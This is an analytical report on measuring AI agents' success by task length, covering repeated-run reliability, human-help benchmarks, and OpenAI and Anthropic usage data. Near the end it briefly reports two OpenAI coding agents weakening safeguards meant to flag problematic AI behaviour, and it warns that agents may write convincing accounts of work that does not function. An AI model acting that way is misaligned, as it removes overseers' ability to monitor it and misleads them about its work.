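Someone who wants an agent to do the same job every week needs it to succeed repeatedly. Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría (October 2026), whose results Zhao cites, used METR's data to estimate the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs. On average, the ordinary single-run horizon was 2.33 times as long as this four-run horizon on the original suite and 2.39 times as long on the January 2026 suite. An agent with an ordinary horizon of two hours would therefore have a four-run horizon of about 50 minutes.

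If the hazard were constant on every task, the horizon would be a quarter as long, or 30 minutes. The actual reduction is smaller because agents tend to succeed on the same tasks each time. For the same reason, multiplying an average success rate by itself underestimates how often agents succeed repeatedly. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial auditing tasks, reports how often recent models pass every one of several runs, but it doesn't sort its tasks by human time.

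| Model | One run | All of four runs | All of eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 50% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 17% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 7% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 passed all eight runs on 44% of the tasks, some but not all on about 43%, and none on the remaining 13%. If each run of every task had an independent 69% chance of passing, it would have passed all eight on only 5% of the tasks.

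GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same success rate on a single run, but GLM-5.2 succeeds every time on about one task in six. A user could learn which tasks those are and stop checking its work on them. Kimi K3 has almost no such tasks, so someone would have to check its work on every run.

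## Tests that compare agents with and without human help

Experimenters can measure how much human help adds, which usage records can't show, by giving an agent the same tasks with and without help. If nothing else differs, the difference in success is the effect of the help on those tasks. But other things often differ too, such as the number of steps or attempts the agent gets.

Researchers have used four main designs.

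| Design | What counts as help | Who decides when it comes | How it can give away the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hints | Questions or subtasks written in advance | The experimenter | A hint names something the agent was supposed to find |
| Simulated user | Answers to questions about the task | Usually the agent | The user knows more than a real one would |
| Expert takeover | An expert's actions during the run | The expert | The expert does the hard part |
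| Repair or redo | Feedback, corrections or a fresh start after a failed attempt | The reviewer | Feedback lists what the grader will check |

Few of these studies report results by how long the tasks take humans, so there are hardly any pairs of success curves for the same agent with and without help.

### What a paired comparison measures

Suppose an agent attempts 40 four-hour tasks, once alone and once with help.

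| | Succeeded with help | Failed with help |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded alone | 10 | 2 |
| Failed alone | 14 | 14 |

The agent succeeds on 12 tasks alone (30%) and 24 with help (60%), a gain of 30 percentage points. A rough 95% interval is

gain ± 1.96 × √((d − gain²)/n)

where *n* is the number of tasks and *d* is the share of them with different outcomes in the two conditions, here 16 out of 40. This gives 30 points plus or minus 17. With a separate set of 40 tasks for each condition, the margin would be 21 points, because one set might happen to be harder.

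The comparison has to include every task, even those in which the helper did nothing. Looking only at runs with an intervention would have the same problem as usage records, since helpers choose when to step in. It would take several runs in each condition to tell whether help did harm on the two tasks that the agent completed only when alone.

### Fixed hints

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), an early example from computer security, tested eight models on 40 tasks from hacking competitions, where the aim is to find a secret string called a flag. It measured human time by how long the first team to solve each task took, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. These are the fastest competitors' times, so they aren't comparable with METR's.

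Each agent attempted the tasks unguided and then with a series of questions leading to the flag. In one task, the second question asked which file contained a flaw in the password check. The third asked about the flawed operator and included the file's name, which gave away the answer to the second. An agent built on GPT-4o got the second question wrong, answered the third correctly and went on to find the flag.

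The overall gain from guidance was small. With one attempt per task, the eight models together found 31 flags in 320 unguided attempts and 35 in 320 guided ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 17.5% to 15% with guidance, while GPT-4o's rose from 12.5% to 17.5%. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so differences this small could easily be chance.

The hints had a larger effect on the length of the longest task an agent could solve. Without them, no model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, but GPT-4o solved a 52-minute task with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also with hints, later solved one that had taken just over two hours, using a different scaffold and three attempts. However, Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 steps for an unguided task and five steps for each question in a guided one, so an agent had 25 steps for a guided task with five questions.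 The extra steps may explain some of the hints' apparent benefit.

### Answering the agent's questions

Experiments with simulated users usually start by removing information from a task. Another language model plays the user, who has the missing details and supplies them if the agent asks. The agent's success rate on the original task shows how well it could do if it recovered all of them.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with and without a user's help on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, which GPT-4o had shortened into vague summaries. The agents seldom asked the user questions on their own, so they were required to. Every model resolved more issues with the user's help than without it. With that help, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

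The simulated user also knew which files needed editing, which someone reporting a bug often wouldn't. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 60% of the issues for which it obtained these file locations and 38% of the others. It obtained them for only 9% of issues, so even if the locations caused the whole difference, they added two points to its overall rate. DeepSeek-V2 obtained locations for 31% of issues and resolved 13% of those, compared with under 5% of the rest. By the same calculation, the locations could account for more than a third of its successes.

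Agents do much worse when they have to notice for themselves that something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 coding and database tasks with three to five gaps each. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. A simulated person answered questions about these gaps and called all other questions irrelevant. To exclude tasks that agents could pass by guessing, Trinh and colleagues kept only those that agents passed at most 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions.

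With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three runs. When it had to ask for the missing details, it completed 39%. On the coding tasks, its rate fell from 69% to 9%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 67% to 1%. The answers were available throughout, but Opus asked about only 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 35% of those in the coding tasks. A small gain from help in this kind of test can mean that the agent asked too little, even if the help was good.

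An answer can also come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing by inserting the missing information at fixed points instead of letting the agent decide when to ask. The table gives the share of tool-use tasks that agents completed in at least one of three runs, when the missing detail was either the goal or the data source.

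| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Correcting an agent's goal lost most of its benefit by 30% of the way through a task, because an agent with the wrong goal soon does work that it can't use. The samples are small, with at most 28 combinations of task and model per column. In the coding tasks, agents that learned a missing constraint 90% of the way through still succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% without it. This contradicts Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that information arriving after the midpoint is worse than none.

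When the agents could choose, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the agent inspects the existing materials and questions a simulated client before it starts coding. This prevents late answers, but some gaps become visible only during the work. In the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and run queries, but only 11% when it had just the written request.

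### Experts who step in

A human expert who can take over at any time gives much stronger help. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in professional software, includes a small test of this in a code editor. The expert watched the agent, took control to correct serious errors, then handed control back. In another condition, the agent could ask the expert to perform an action. The table covers the harder of the two levels tested.

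| Agent | Alone | Agent could ask | Expert could take over | Takeovers per task | Expert's operating time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 33% | 73% | 2.9 | 47.5 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7% | 13% | 67% | 3.9 | 62.4 seconds |

These percentages are consistent with a set of 15 tasks, so each agent completed one more task when it could ask for help. GPT-5 asked only 0.3 times per task on average.

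Without help, GPT-5 succeeded four times as often as Qwen2.5-VL, but when an expert could take over, their rates were almost the same. Both reached 100% on the easier level. An expert who may do any part of the work can make almost any run succeed, so the assisted success rate is a poor measure of the agent unless it is reported with how much the expert did.

### Repairing or redoing failed work

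People can also help after the agent has finished, by giving feedback on failed work. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 322 simple, fixed-price jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Experienced freelancers graded the work against a list of criteria and gave feedback on each criterion, and the agents then retried the jobs they had failed. One round of feedback raised GPT-5's success rate from 19.6% to 33.5% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 39.8% to 51.2%.

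The feedback listed the criteria the agent had failed, and the graders used the same criteria for the second attempt. Real clients seldom give such complete feedback. Yi and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't let agents retry without feedback, so some of the gain may come simply from having a second chance.

When a person finishes an agent's work, the useful measure is how long that takes. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined 15 code changes that an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made for two large open-source projects. None was ready to merge. METR's researchers estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average, compared with 1.3 hours for the original human work. The four changes that passed the projects' tests needed about 26 minutes each, which implies about 48 minutes each for the eleven that failed. These are rough guesses by people who didn't maintain the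 projects, but they suggest that a failed attempt can save some work and that a change that passes the tests may still need a lot more.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a benchmark by OpenAI, estimated the total time for professional tasks in 44 occupations. An expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

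M + R + (1 − w) × H

where *M* is the model's running time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the share of results that graders preferred to a human expert's, and *H* is the human time.

Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's output. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per task and won 39% of comparisons. If an expert tries GPT-5 first and does the task by hand when it loses, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of comparisons, so trying it first would take 464 minutes, longer than working without it. A model has to win more than about 28% of comparisons to save time. Even a model that always won would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still have to review its output.

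The formula overstates the time needed by counting a complete redo whenever the model doesn't win. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing results, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% were bad or catastrophic. If experts redid just that proportion of the results that didn't win, the expected time would fall to about three hours. But the formula also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which made up roughly 3% of the ratings.

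The models also won most often on tasks that took humans under two hours and less often as tasks got longer, so each range of task lengths needs its own win rate and review time.

### Whether help saves labour

For each time bucket, a study of human help should report the gain in success, the number of interventions per task and the human minutes spent per completed task. Those minutes should include time spent watching, answering, checking and intervening. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people spent only 14 to 24 seconds intervening, yet users of one tool were neutral about whether it had made them faster.

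The time developers spend waiting for an agent is harder to count. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) reports that developers spent 12.5 minutes of effort per task with a coding agent, compared with 25.1 minutes with a code-suggesting copilot. With the agent's running time included, its total was 27.9 minutes. The agent therefore saves labour only if developers can do something else while they wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person answering questions from several agents, each of which can work on other parts of its task until the answer comes.

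Suppose human help raises an agent's success rate on four-hour tasks from 30% to 60% and takes 40 minutes of a person's time per attempt. Suppose also that a person redoes every failed task from scratch.

| Human minutes per task | Agent alone | Agent with help |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 0 | 40 |
| Redoing failures | 0.7 × 240 = 168 | 0.4 × 240 = 96 |
| Total | 168 | 136 |

Help saves 32 minutes per task, or 19%. Checking the results would add time to both totals, but if it takes the same time in both cases, the 32-minute saving doesn't change.

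The help costs 40 ÷ 0.6, or about 67 minutes, per task the agent completes. But the agent would have completed half of those tasks anyway, so each additional success costs 40 ÷ 0.3, or about 133 minutes. That is still well below the 240 minutes a person would need. In general, help saves labour if

gain in success × time to redo a failed task > minutes of help per attempt

For four-hour tasks, the left side is 0.3 × 240, or 72 minutes. For two-hour tasks with the same gain, it is 36 minutes, so 40 minutes of help would take more labour than it saved.

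The saving also shrinks if people can repair failed work. Suppose repairs take 60% of the original human time, roughly what METR estimated for changes that failed their tests. Help then saves about 43 minutes of repairs but takes 40 minutes to give. If successful results also need finishing work that takes a third of the original human time, help saves only about 19 minutes of later work, so it isn't worth giving.

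The expert takeovers in *ProSoftArena* also fail this test, despite their large effect on success. Tasks at the harder level take a person 83 seconds on average across all the software in the benchmark. GPT-5's 47-point gain would save about 39 seconds of redoing failed tasks, but the expert spent 47.5 seconds operating the computer, plus time watching. This comparison is approximate because tasks in the code editor may take more or less time than the average.

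Small experiments may also fail to show whether help saves labour. In the example with four-hour tasks, help must raise success by at least 17 points to save as much labour as it uses. The paired test of 40 tasks gave a 95% interval of 13 to 47 points, so it would not show whether the help saved any labour.

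## What OpenAI's records of its own researchers show

In autumn 2026 OpenAI published two sets of success rates for coding agents doing real work for its own researchers. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. By mid-August, agents there were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. In October, according to The Rundown AI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, and for more than two thirds of researchers the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. Much of the data therefore comes from people who can't have been watching their agents closely.

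### The September method

Besides using its AI classifier to judge outcomes, OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimated human time and recorded whether anyone had intervened.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why an evaluation script crashes. The agent changes a file, but the script still crashes. The researcher mentions that the data has moved, and the agent fixes the problem. This task needs three labels: the time it would take a human (perhaps three hours), the outcome (success), and the number of interventions (one). If the researcher had closed the session without running the script again, the outcome might have been uncertain.

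OpenAI's chart of success over time leaves out uncertain outcomes and any point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. If each session has one user, the user minimum makes the session minimum redundant, since 50 users must have had at least 50 sessions. A point that barely qualifies is still imprecise. With 50 independent sessions and a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The threshold is hardest to meet for the rarest tasks, which are likely to be the longest.

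Success rates generally rose from January to July in several time buckets, though OpenAI plotted these rates without listing them in the text. The figure it did state, that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved help, puts an upper limit on unassisted success, because

unassisted success rate = overall success rate × (1 − share of successes with help)

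The unassisted rate must have been less than half the overall rate. If agents eventually succeeded on 70% of these tasks, for example, they succeeded alone on fewer than 35%. "Over half" doesn't set a lower limit on the unassisted rate, since it could mean 51% or 95%.

The amount of help is also unknown, because a task counts as assisted whether the researcher made a five-word correction or spent an hour debugging with the agent. Use of the agents grew quickly, so most of the tasks probably come from the later months. If agents needed less help by the summer, a six-month total would partly hide that change.

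### The November figures

OpenAI's second report, *The jagged frontier*, came out on November 18 and included unassisted success rates, which EconoTimes reported for two buckets.

| Human time | March | October | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% | 23 points |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% | 22 points |

Gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each bucket had only 50 independent tasks per month, the margin of error on the change would be about 18 points for the shorter tasks and 16 for the longer ones. The actual task counts are probably much higher, although tasks from the same person or project aren't fully independent.

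In March the odds of unassisted success were half as high in the longer bucket as in the shorter one, and in October they were 63% as high. The curve may therefore have flattened somewhat, but two buckets are too few to establish its shape.

The kind of work made a much bigger difference than task length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs trained models and serves them to users. That 54-point gap is about five times the gap between the two length buckets in October.

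Some of the 54 points may still come from differences in human time, if the monitoring tasks were shorter. Human time is also an awkward measure for monitoring, because a person who watches a training run for four hours spends most of that time waiting, and the task's time label depends on whether the waiting counts.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treated the 25% unassisted success rate as a 75% failure rate, but some tasks that the agent didn't complete alone may have succeeded with help. In the earlier invented bucket of 100 tasks, agents completed 30 alone and 32 with help, so 38 failed, not 70. With an unassisted success rate of 25%, the failure rate for this kind of code could be anywhere from zero to 75%.

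A higher success rate also doesn't mean that research speeds up by the same amount. In September, OpenAI warned that as agents take over some tasks, the ones they can't do will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Computing power is another limit. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind measures like these.

### Why the two reports don't form one series

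September's success rates include tasks that agents completed with help, while November's exclude them. A chart that continued September's line with November's figures might show a sharp drop after July, even if the agents had improved throughout.

EconoTimes reports that OpenAI used an updated method to compare March with October. If the update changed how OpenAI identified a task, an outcome or an intervention, the old and new methods could produce different success rates even for unassisted work in the same month.

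The two published figures for four-to-eight-hour tasks cover different months, so they can't be combined into a reliable overall success rate. Agents completed 35% of these tasks alone in October, and the finding that over half of successes involved help comes from earlier months. Overall success in October would have been above 70% if that share still held, but 50% if it had fallen to 30%.

Both reports cover March, so OpenAI could apply both methods to that month's sessions to show how much of the difference between the reports comes from the method. Until it does, the November report's figures for March and October are best compared only with each other.

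### How the task mix can raise the average

OpenAI's caution about a changing task mix applies even to that comparison. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of the easy tasks in a bucket and 25% of the hard ones. If 20% of the tasks are easy, its average success rate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 25%, or 36%. If researchers then hand over more easy tasks, raising their share of the bucket to 40%, the average rises to 47% even though the agent hasn't changed.

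Those two rates are close to the real ones for monitoring and serving code, and there is evidence that the mix shifted in this direction. For the September report, OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by kind of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, and agents later proved very successful at monitoring.

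Token counts are a poor measure of the number of tasks, because an agent that rereads a training run's logs all night may use many tokens on one task. OpenAI's breakdown also doesn't show how the mix changed within each time bucket.

The mix of tasks would have had to change drastically to explain the whole rise. If success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for everything else, monitoring would have to grow from none of a bucket's tasks to 39% of them to raise the bucket's average from 25% to 46%. This calculation is rough, because real buckets contain more than two kinds of work, some of which may have success rates below 25%.

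Changes in the mix of tasks can also hide progress. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating more high-level work and more tasks that would take a human a long time. It also estimated that, between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users of Codex, its coding agent, who had made a request that would take a human more than an hour rose to 70.2%. People who trust an agent with harder work may also give it harder tasks within the same task-length bucket, which would hold down the average success rate.

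Some of the change came from shifts in what researchers worked on and who used agents, rather than in what agents were good at. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment work, counted in workweeks, grew by 77% from January to September. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, staff moving into the field and the aftermath of a security incident in July. In January the median researcher used coding agents only modestly, so the early records come disproportionately from enthusiasts, who may have been better at writing requests or more willing to try difficult tasks.

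### Separating better agents from easier tasks

The calculation is simple if the success rate and share of each kind of task are known for both months. The invented figures below reproduce the published rise for two-to-four-hour tasks.

| Kind of task | Share in March | Success in March | Share in October | Success in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 20% | 55% | 40% | 70% |
| Harder | 80% | 15% | 60% | 30% |
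| Whole bucket | 100% | 23% | 100% | 46% |

The agent improved by 15 points on each kind of task, but the bucket's average rose by 23. To remove the effect of the mix, an analyst can apply October's success rates to March's shares:

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%

With the mix of tasks held constant, success rises from 23% to 38%. The other eight points of the overall increase come from the larger share of easier tasks. Using October's shares for both months also gives a gain of 15 points. When some kinds of task improve more than others, the two choices of shares give different results, so both are worth reporting.

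Fixed weights correct only for changes in the mix of defined categories. For example, researchers might keep delegating the same amount of serving code but learn to pick simpler jobs within it. The method also can't handle a kind of task that nobody delegated in March, because there is no earlier success rate to compare against.

Publishing a separate curve for each kind of work avoids choosing weights and is more useful to readers. The 79% and 25% figures are a start, but each is an average over eleven weeks, so neither shows a trend. Finer breakdowns soon have too little data. If OpenAI split every bucket among the six phases of research, many monthly points could fall below its threshold of 50 users.

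To control for differences between tasks that no category captures, OpenAI could save a random set of March requests, together with the code and data as they stood, and run both the March and October agents on them without help. Some tasks would be hard to preserve, such as monitoring a live training run. The newer agent's training data might also include the solutions, or the agent might find them in a later version of the code if the test doesn't block access to it. The sample would also gradually become less representative of current work.

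Random assignment, which METR used in its pilot, would keep the tasks current. OpenAI could send a small random share of new requests to an older agent, so that both agents got the same mix of tasks on average. The assignment would have to happen after the researcher wrote the request, or people would save their harder work for the better agent. Even then, researchers who noticed they had the weaker agent might intervene sooner, which would further lower its unassisted success rate.

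### How errors in the labels affect each rate

Holding the mix constant doesn't help if the labels are wrong, and the same mistake can affect the overall and unassisted success rates differently.

| Mistake | Overall success rate | Unassisted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A failed task drops out as uncertain | Too high | Too high |
| A task completed with help drops out as uncertain | Too low | Too high |
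| The classifier takes an unassisted failure for a success | Too high | Too high |
| The classifier misses an intervention in a successful task | No effect | Too high |
| The classifier counts a harmless message as an intervention in a successful task | No effect | Too low |
| Someone has to repair a "successful" result later | Too high | Too high if nobody intervened earlier |

Removing assisted successes raises the unassisted rate, as in the second row, because they count in its denominator but not in its numerator.

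Dropped tasks distort a trend most when the reasons for dropping them change. Suppose agents complete 30 of every 100 tasks alone throughout the year. At first the classifier marks ten of those successes as uncertain, so they are dropped and the reported rate is 20 out of 90, or 22%. Later it recognises all 30, but researchers with many agents running have begun to abandon failing sessions without comment. If 20 failures are dropped as uncertain, the reported rate is 30 out of 80, or 38%. Reporting the share of uncertain outcomes for each bucket and month would reveal a problem of this size.

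The remaining tasks are also a biased sample of research. The classifier can more easily judge a program that runs or a test that passes than a proposal for an experiment, which may not prove good or bad for weeks. The researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report still criticised agents' judgement about research, according to The Rundown AI. Success rates that exclude uncertain outcomes are probably least informative about work that requires such judgement.

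### Mistakes by the classifier

Suppose the classifier wrongly labels a share *f* of the other tasks as unassisted successes, and misses a share *m* of the real ones. Then

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

If both kinds of mistake occurred 10% of the time, November's figures would change as follows.

| Human time and month | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours, March | 23% | 16% |
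| Two to four hours, October | 46% | 45% |
| Four to eight hours, March | 13% | 4% |
| Four to eight hours, October | 35% | 31% |

Correcting for the classifier's errors changes the low success rates most. When real successes are rare, the classifier can mistake many other tasks for successes, so a modest error rate could account for most of the reported 13%. If the error rates stayed constant, the agents improved more than the reported figures show. The corrected gain in the longer bucket is about 27 points instead of 22.

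Errors that grow over time can have the opposite effect. Newer agents may write more convincing accounts of work that doesn't function, and a classifier that relies on those accounts would count more failures as successes. If the true rate stayed at 23%, a rise in *f* from 10% to 20% would lift the reported rate from 28% to 36%.

In September, OpenAI called its measurement efforts preliminary and described success rates as "complex to develop and validate". The report's main text gives no error rates for the classifier. OpenAI could check the classifier by asking researchers about a random sample of their recent tasks and comparing their answers with its labels. The sample would have to cover each task-length bucket and several months, because accuracy could differ between short and long tasks or between old and new agents.

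Besides being inaccurate, the estimates of human time could drift. Epoch AI points out that engineers without AI would build less or build differently. If a classifier estimates human time from what the agent produced, an agent that writes far more code than necessary could make a one-hour request look like a four-hour task. Easy requests would then move into the longer buckets and raise the success rates for those buckets. Estimating the time from the original request would reduce this problem, though short requests often leave out much of the work.

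### Help that the records miss

A researcher can help an agent without sending it a message, for instance by correcting a file, restarting a stuck machine or opening a new session with better instructions. If the classifier processes only the original session, it may count the result as an unassisted success. If the researcher opens a new session, one task may appear as a failure followed by an unassisted success.

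It is also easy to mistake a harmless message for help. For example, "Now make the plot blue" may be a new request rather than a correction. In the invented bucket, 30 successes were counted as unassisted and 32 as assisted. If eight of the unassisted successes had received unseen help, the true unassisted rate would be 22%. If instead ten of the assisted successes had received only harmless messages, it would be 40%. The overall success rate is 62% in both cases, so it is safer to use when interventions are hard to identify.

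How closely researchers watch their agents affects the unassisted rate, even when every label is correct. A researcher running one agent may correct a mistake that the agent was about to notice, while a researcher running four may not look until the end. Suppose agents would have recovered alone in 12 of the 32 assisted successes. If busy researchers stopped intervening in those 12, the unassisted rate would rise from 30% to 42% without any improvement in the agents. Watching less closely could also lower overall success, because some tasks that needed help wouldn't get it.

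Tighter security controls, by contrast, could lower the unassisted success rate for reasons unrelated to skill. The Rundown AI reports that, according to OpenAI's announcement of its Astra model, production checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work. If a check stops a session, the task may look like a failure by the agent, and if a researcher restarts it, that may count as an intervention.

### Repairs after the session

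Some faults appear only after the period covered by the classifier's evidence. In the study by METR (2025), the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but all of its code changes that were reviewed needed repairs. A classifier that treated passing tests as success would have missed all the remaining work.

That agent is old, but stronger models still produce work that needs correction. On October 6 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. People had a strong reason to check those results closely, but an ordinary data-processing script gets much less scrutiny, and a fault in it might not surface until an experiment gives strange results weeks later.

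An agent can also do damage elsewhere while completing the requested task. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A label that records only whether the agent did what the researcher asked would not capture such harm.

OpenAI could measure the later work by following a random sample of successful tasks for several weeks and recording how much of the agent's code remained in use and how long people spent repairing it. The sample would especially need to include long tasks, because they produce more code that could fail and a reviewer is less likely to have read all of it.

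## Success by task length among wider groups of users and in other work

OpenAI's researchers are unusually experienced users of AI, and most timed tests of agents involve software. In studies of ordinary users and other occupations, success rates fall much less steeply as tasks get longer. In some kinds of work, the time a task takes a person barely predicts whether an AI will succeed at it.

### Single requests and conversations

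Anthropic (2026) compared success by estimated human time in two samples for the January edition of its Economic Index, a report series on how people use Claude. The samples were a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer chat product, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Both came from one week in November 2025, when most usage was of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A conversation can include many user messages, but an API record is a single input and output because nothing links a request to earlier ones.

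Claude labelled both samples, judging from each transcript whether the task had succeeded and estimating how long a person would have needed alone. Anthropic checked the conversation labels against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of transcripts on which users had given feedback, and used internal and synthetic data to check the API labels. Claude's answers to a simple question about success sometimes matched the human ratings better than its answers to a detailed one. Anthropic calls the resulting measures "directionally accurate" and warns against treating them as exact.

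| | API records | Claude.ai conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 49% | 67% |
| Average estimated human time | 1.7 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Human time at which the fitted line reaches 50% | 3.5 hours | about 19 hours (extrapolated) |

The success rate on API tasks fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. Anthropic reports these figures but no slopes. If the fitted API line is linear in hours, it falls by about three percentage points per hour. A Claude.ai line that passed through the averages in the table and reached 50% at 19 hours would fall by about one point per hour.

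The second slope is especially rough, because a fitted line needn't pass through the averages. At 1.7 hours, the API line gives a success rate of about 56%, above the actual average of 49%. This is probably because each point used to fit the line represents a kind of task rather than a single request. Anthropic sorted requests using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation, and averaged success and human time for each entry. If rare and common kinds of task count equally, poor results on a few very common kinds lower the overall average but hardly move the line.

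Averaging by kind of task can also hide the effect of length. Suppose Claude succeeds on 80% of one-hour coding requests and 40% of nine-hour ones, and three quarters of the coding requests are the one-hour kind. The average coding request then takes three hours and succeeds 70% of the time. Suppose writing is easier, with success rates of 90% at one hour and 50% at nine, and the requests are split evenly between the two lengths. The average writing request takes five hours and succeeds 70% of the time. A line through the two averages is flat, even though success drops by 40 points between one hour and nine in both kinds of work.

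### Why the conversational curve is flatter

One possible reason is that users correct Claude. A conversation can count as a success if Claude's first answer is poor but its second, after the user objects, is good. The curve therefore combines success with and without human help. Correction also narrows the gap between short and long tasks, because long tasks have more failures to correct. If correction turned half of the failures at every length into successes, success rates of 60% on short tasks and 45% on long ones would rise to 80% and 72.5%, and the gap would shrink from 15 points to 7.5.

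Later editions of the index show how much users contribute. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The difference was about three points within the same narrowly defined task, and about four after Anthropic also accounted for the model, purpose and country. Experienced users may have learned to get more out of Claude, but people who got poor results may also have left before six months. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Many of those 13 exchanges were probably new requests or changes of mind rather than corrections.

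Users can also split a long job into steps and check each one before asking for the next, as Anthropic suggests. A conversation of eight one-hour requests might then count as an eight-hour task, although Claude never had to do more than an hour's work at a time. If the user opened a new conversation for each step, the same job would appear in the data as eight short tasks.

The third possibility is that people mainly bring Claude the long tasks that suit it. This would raise the success rate on long tasks, just as a larger share of easier tasks can raise the average in OpenAI's records. API customers choose their tasks too, so selection can explain the difference between the curves only if it raises success on long tasks more in chat than through the API.

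The kinds of work also differ. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 52% of API use but 36% of Claude.ai use, where people more often wanted help with coursework or personal matters. On Claude.ai, Claude succeeded at 61% of software requests, which would have taken a person 3.3 hours on average, and at 78% of requests about managing everyday life, which averaged 1.8 hours. Even if success fell by three percentage points for each extra hour of task length, the 1.5-hour difference would account for only about five points of the 17-point gap.

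The API curve may not measure only unassisted success either. Some records come from the middle of a session, and Claude Code splits a coding job into several API calls, so Claude may have judged part of a task as if it were the whole. Anthropic could test the effect of correction by scoring only the first response in each conversation. If that curve were as steep as the API's, later messages would probably explain why the curve for whole conversations is flatter.

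### What people ask Codex to do

Widely quoted figures from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) also sort real use by how long the tasks would take a person, but they don't measure success. The study covers Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. To estimate task length, the researchers took a random 0.1% of the individual accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. A language model read the requests and estimated how long each would take an experienced person without AI.

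In December 2025, 2.1% of these users made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%, nearly ten times what it was at the start of the year. The share who made at least one request that would take more than an hour roughly doubled from 35.4%. For requests of more than half an hour, OpenAI put the share at 80.6% in May.

The model estimated the time from the request, before Codex had started work, so the figures don't measure success. A user who asks for a complete accounting program counts towards the 25.6% even if Codex delivers something useless or stops after ten minutes. The rise is weak evidence that some of these requests succeed, because people might make fewer of them if they always failed. But trying takes little effort, and the data don't show how often users tried again.

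The figures also count users, not requests, so one long request in a month is enough. The share of users who make at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

where *q* is the chance that any one request is that long and *n* is the number of requests each user makes. If *q* is 0.1%, a user who makes 21 requests a month has about a 2.1% chance of making a long one, and a user who makes 296 has a 25.6% chance. Requests per user would have had to grow fourteenfold to explain the whole rise, but any smaller growth would explain part of it. The users also changed. The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January and June, so most of the users in May probably weren't there in December.

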